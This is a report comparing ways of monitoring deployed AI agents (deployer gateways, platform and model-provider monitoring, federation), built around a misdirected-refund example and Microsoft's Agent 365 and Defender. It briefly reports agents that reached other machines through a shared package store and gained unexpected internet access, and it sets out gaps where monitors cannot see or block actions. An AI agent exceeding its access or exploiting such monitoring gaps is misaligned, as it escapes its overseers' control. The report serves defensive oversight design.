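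In the simplest arrangement, each owner monitors its own part and shares no records with the others. The model provider runs classifiers on model calls, the payment processor runs a fraud filter on payments, and the retailer reviews its orders and complaints. A company that buys an agent on standard terms will usually get something close to this by default.

A deployer can instead send every call through its own gateway. The runtime passes each model call and tool call to the retailer's gateway, which checks it, forwards it and writes a copy to a log store the retailer controls. The retailer can enforce this for payments by keeping the processor's credential inside the gateway, so the runtime has no other way to issue a refund. Model calls are harder to capture, because the platform makes them under its own account and would have to agree to reroute them.

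Under platform monitoring, the company that supplies the runtime keeps the records. It checks each step and gives the retailer a dashboard and alerts. Microsoft does this for agents built with Copilot Studio. Its security product, Defender, examines each tool call before it runs and allows or blocks it (Microsoft, 2026).

A model provider can monitor all its customers without receiving any new data, because the text of every call already reaches its servers. It compares activity within and between accounts, and warns or suspends the account holder. Anthropic and OpenAI already look for misuse of their models this way, but they don't look for errors such as an agent sending a refund to the wrong person.

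In a federated arrangement, owners keep their own records in a common format and answer one another's queries. The retailer could ask the processor whether refund `rf_55018` went to the account on the order, and receive only a yes or no. Sharma and Shah allow for a version where each organisation controls its own domain and shares policies with the others, but they have not tested it. Companies use the first four arrangements today, but only parts of federated monitoring exist for agents.

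### The misdirected refund under each arrangement

Suppose that the £84 payment settles three hours after the agent's request and that the processor has not restricted payees. The times in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Who notices first | From which record | How soon | Power at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every owner separately | The customer | Her bank statement | About five days | None over the payment, which has settled |
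| Deployer's gateway | The retailer | The order lookup and the payment request | Under a second with a matching rule; five minutes without | Block the payment, or ask the processor to cancel it |
| Platform monitoring | The customer, then perhaps the platform | Her bank statement, then complaints from several shops | Five days, then weeks | Stop or repair the agent at every shop |
| Model provider monitoring | The customer | Her bank statement | About five days | The provider can suspend the platform's account |
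| Federated | The retailer | The processor's answer to a routine query | About ten minutes | Ask the processor to cancel the payment |

The platform does badly here even though its runtime handles both account numbers. A general check written for thousands of businesses would not include this retailer's rule that refunds go back to the account that paid. The retailer might be able to add the rule in the platform's settings, but the check would still fail if the runtime had dropped the line with the correct account. The gateway avoids this problem because it copied the order before the runtime shortened anything.

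Platform monitoring is better at finding faults that affect many shops. Suppose the runtime misdirects one refund in 2,000 and a small shop makes 1,000 refunds a month. The shop has about one misdirected refund every two months and will probably treat each as an accident. A platform serving 400 such shops has about 200 a month, which is enough to find what they have in common if the shops report them.

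Under federation, the result depends on when the retailer queries the processor. If it sends a query about every refund, it learns of the mismatch while someone can still cancel the payment. If it asks only after a complaint, the customer notices first, as in the arrangement without sharing. The shared identifiers would then speed up the investigation but not save the £84.

### Six points of comparison

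| Arrangement | Coverage | Delay | Privacy | Independence | Cost | Effect of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every owner separately | Each part, but not the handoffs | Days for faults between parts | No extra copies | Owners judge their own work | Low | One part goes unwatched |
| Deployer's gateway | Calls that pass through it | Under a second | Deployer holds a full copy | Separate from the platform and the model provider | High for the deployer | All the deployer's agents stop or run unchecked |
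| Platform monitoring | Agents on that platform | Seconds for known faults | Few extra copies | Platform judges its own runtime | Mostly within the platform's fee | All the platform's customers lose the check |
| Model provider monitoring | Text of calls to its models | Seconds for known misuse | Provider examines customers' text | Separate from the runtime, but not from the model | Mostly the provider's | Customers on many platforms lose the check |
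| Federated | Whatever the members agree to answer | Minutes if queries are routine | Answers move, full records do not | Owners can contradict one another | Shared, with much to negotiate | Some queries go unanswered |

A gateway that is down for 0.1 per cent of the year is out of service for almost nine hours. At 360 refunds an hour, about 3,150 refunds would either wait or go out unchecked, depending on how the retailer had set up the gateway. Since a late refund does less harm than a misdirected one, the retailer should normally make the refunds wait.

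A federated system would probably fail more often but less completely. If an investigation needs answers from five owners, and each independently meets the deadline 95 per cent of the time, all five answers arrive on time only 77 per cent of the time. Four answers may still be enough to find the step where the wrong account entered. Negotiation is the larger drawback. Seven owners need 21 agreements if they negotiate in pairs, but each signs only once under a common agreement.

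### What Microsoft's multi-vendor products can see and block

Microsoft offers two products that it says cover agents from several vendors, which would give a deployer some central control without having to build a gateway. Agent 365 keeps a register of agents and displays their activity, and Defender can block some of their actions. However, the deployer cannot necessarily see or stop what a registered agent does.

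According to Microsoft, agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry or the Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot are integrated automatically. As of June 2026, an administrator could also connect an account on Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce or Databricks Genie and press a button to copy its list of agents. Scheduled copying was planned but not yet available, so a new agent on one of these platforms would stay off the register until someone pressed the button again. The feature was a preview not meant for production use, though Microsoft (2026) planned a general release for July.

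Microsoft's *Agent observability* explains that an outside agent's activity is visible only if its developer adds a component that sends spans in OpenTelemetry's format. Microsoft says customers and developers decide what those agents send. If the refund platform left out the payee, Microsoft's store would not contain it either.

Some records can also disappear without an error. Microsoft warns developers that "200 OK", the usual reply to a successful web request, does not prove that its service took in the data. Microsoft's *Agent 365 observability concepts* explains, for example, that the service replies 200 but discards everything in the request if nobody at the customer's company has the right licence. A run that lacks the top span for the agent's whole task does not appear in the admin centre, although security staff can still search for its model and tool calls in Defender.

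Blocking covers less than either the register or the activity records. Microsoft has offered a preview in which Defender examines actions at a tool gateway and can stop them before they run. According to Trent's newsletter, this covers only tool calls that pass through Microsoft's Work IQ tools or tools that the customer has registered with Agent 365. Microsoft lists partner agents from Adobe and Achievers as registered and observable but without Work IQ. A customer might therefore see what these agents do but be unable to block it unless the agents use tools the customer has registered. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* reports that Defender inspects prompts and replies for agents built with Copilot Studio and Foundry.

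| Agent | In the register | Activity visible | Tool calls that Defender can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built with Copilot Studio | Automatically | Yes, including prompts and replies | Each call, before it runs |
| On one of the four outside platforms | After an administrator copies the list | If the developer adds the component | Those that pass through the tool gateway |
| On any other platform, such as the refund agent | If the developer connects it | If the developer adds the component | Those that pass through the tool gateway |

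The refund agent runs on another company's platform and calls the payment processor directly. Unless the platform's developers did extra work, neither product would show or stop the £84 refund. Neither would show the returns employee's unapproved agent, which runs on an online service that nobody connected.

Connecting an outside platform also creates a risk. To connect Bedrock, Microsoft asks the customer for a key that can list, run and delete agents, but the permissions it specifies do not include reading the records of past runs. Anyone who stole several such keys could delete a company's agents on several platforms at once.

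### The argument over monitoring by model providers

Most agents run on models from three companies, so those companies could monitor agents that nobody else watches. The returns employee's agent is missing from the retailer's register, but its calls still reach a model provider. A shop with no security staff would also get some protection. A provider that served 50 shops could detect a fraudster who tried the same trick once at each, even though each shop's log would contain only one odd request. The provider can also read reasoning that its customers never receive.

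One objection is that this would make businesses depend even more on a few companies. A faulty update to a provider's monitor could block legitimate refunds at thousands of shops or miss the same fraud at all of them. A provider should test changes on a small share of traffic first, and platforms should keep a check that does not depend on the provider.

Monitoring would also give providers more power over their customers. A provider would decide what counts as suspicious in businesses it knows little about, and could cut off customers that disagreed. Some providers sell their own agents, so they would be inspecting competitors' work. Written grounds for suspension and a right of appeal would help, but a platform that had built its product around one model could not switch providers quickly.

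Confidentiality is a further problem. Stein and colleagues note that users and application developers often expect privacy from the companies that host models, although hosts might still process the data anonymously for safety. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer systems look for patterns without giving their staff readable text, which may ease this conflict but would also make it harder for the provider to investigate a disputed refund.

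Providers also cannot see what happens inside tools. In the University of Cambridge's press release on the AI Agent Index, Staufer argues that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model. Even with a better classifier, the provider would still lack the payment processor's record of who received the money.

Finally, operators can avoid the provider. Stein and colleagues point out that anyone with suitable hardware could run an openly available model privately, which would leave many small hosts that are hard to collect data from. A fraudster has more reason to do this than an ordinary shop, so coverage would probably be worst among the agents that most need monitoring.

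Provider monitoring is therefore useful against misuse of models and attacks spread across many customers. It is a poor substitute for checking payments, because the provider has neither the retailer's refund policy nor proof of where the money went.

### Central stores and federation

A central log store lets an investigator search every record in one place, with the same clock and identifiers. The deployer can write rules that compare records from different owners without waiting for those owners to respond. The log store is also independent of the platform vendor, which has a stake in the outcome of any investigation of its runtime.

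But a store that holds chats, orders and bank details is attractive to attackers, and whoever administers it may be able to change the evidence. OpenAI's agents turned a shared package store into a route to other machines, and a poorly protected log store could be misused in the same way. A deployer can reduce these risks by keeping its agents' credentials out of the log store and sending fingerprints of the log to another company. The deployer still has only the records that others forward, so it needs test events to find what is missing.

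Federation suits companies that will not hand over their records. When two owners each keep a record of the same payment, either can also expose a false entry in the other's log. Li and Xia give the example of an agent that renews a cloud service for its company. The cloud company sees a valid request but not the employee's original instruction, and the only account of that instruction comes from the customer whose request is in question. They argue that the two companies need to agree on what their evidence means and how to check it, but don't need a central service or universal authority. Li and Xia's trust-evidence envelope is one way to do this, but it is untested.

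Banking offers better evidence that companies can share limited information. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a 2025 trial by Swift, the international bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. It also describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank each recognise that an agent made a purchase. Neither system monitors everything an agent does. Both also had an intermediary network that the banks already used, and a refund platform and a model provider have no such network between them.

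Without such an organisation, companies may never agree on a format. *Risks and Controls* warns that if Microsoft, AWS and Google adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently, agents built with their tools may be unable to use common infrastructure. Even if each member of a federation monitors its own agents perfectly, the members can still miss a harmful pattern that spans all of them. The framework's remedy is shared monitoring of combined data, so even a federation may need a central component.

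Federation also works too slowly for some decisions. In an example from the framework, a buyer's agent checks its $20,000 spending limit once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. The buyer then cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent never checks again and agrees to pay more than the new limit. With perfect logs, both companies could explain the mistake afterwards, but the buyer could not cancel the deal on its own. The agent should have checked its limit again just before committing.

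### When no company has authority over the others

*Risks and Controls*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts systems into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share. For each tier, it sets out who can apply which controls.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The refund agent belongs in this tier even though its components have seven owners, because under the framework, an organisation and the vendor that runs its agent jointly deploy one agent. The tiers concern authority over agents, so the retailer can be responsible for the refund agent without being able to read the platform's records or change its code.

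In federated governance, agents from several organisations interact under agreed rules. Each organisation controls its own agents, while the shared agreement or the operator of a common platform governs what passes between them. An operator could require signed logs, delay large transactions or pause trading when many agents suddenly act alike.

In an open environment, no party has authority over the others. The retailer enters one when a customer's own AI assistant asks the retailer's agent for a refund, because the two may not be bound by any shared rules. The framework lists refund disputes among the tasks for which agents make a growing share of the requests. The retailer can still limit what its own agent may do, cap how often it acts and treat everything the assistant sends as untrusted.

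Some controls are unavailable to everyone in this tier. No widely trusted body issues identities to agents, and no reliable method exists for telling everyone that a credential has been withdrawn. No single operator can stop a fault that is spreading through several companies' tool directories, and one that tried might be legally liable for the interruption. No one is in a position to watch for patterns across all the agents. The framework treats these as problems for standards bodies, governments and groups of companies, because no deployer can solve them alone.

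Controls that work without knowing who is operating an agent are therefore especially valuable. Suppose a fraudster uses 30 assistants, each posing as a different customer, to claim refunds on other people's orders. The retailer may not realise that one person is operating them all, but the fraudster gets nothing if the payment processor sends each refund only to the account used to pay for the order.

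The framework is an analysis based on published research and conversations with a selection of companies, and it did not involve testing these controls. As of mid-2026, those companies rarely connected agents to one another by design. Many of the open-environment failures it describes are plausible but have not been seen at scale. For a retailer, the most immediate concern is customers' assistants, because they have already begun to arrive.

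### Choosing an arrangement

A small shop should probably use its platform's monitoring, because it has nobody to run a gateway or review alerts. It should also restrict payees at the payment processor and read customer complaints, so that one platform fault cannot defeat every safeguard. Platforms already use built-in checks, but Anthropic's tests of Claude Code found misses, which are a reason not to rely on such checks alone.

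A large regulated firm has better reasons to run its own gateway and log store. It may have to keep logs under its control for months, and it can afford staff to examine them. It also has enough bargaining power to make a platform reroute its calls. The evidence comes from individual companies' accounts, such as Gusto's use of a proxy and the financial institution's case numbers, and does not include comparisons with other arrangements. Someone outside the product team should administer the store.

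Central monitoring suits a laboratory's internal agents because one company owns the model, the runtime and most of the machines. OpenAI's system detected an agent's unexpected internet access within minutes in September 2026. But its coverage had gaps before July's attack, which is a reason to let outsiders check what the central system covers. The laboratory also needs monitors that its agents cannot edit, and staff who can stop a run without asking the team that owns it.

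Independent companies in a chain will usually need federation, since none of them can order the others to hand over records. Of the three arrangements, federation has the least evidence behind it. Neither Li and Xia nor Sharma and Shah have shown that a full federated system works, but OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations once they compared a few details, which suggests that even limited exchange can help. Companies in a chain could begin by putting a shared reference on every payment, naming a contact who answers at any hour, and agreeing how quickly each must respond. They could then test the arrangement by deliberately misdirecting a refund between accounts they own and timing how long they take to find and cancel it.
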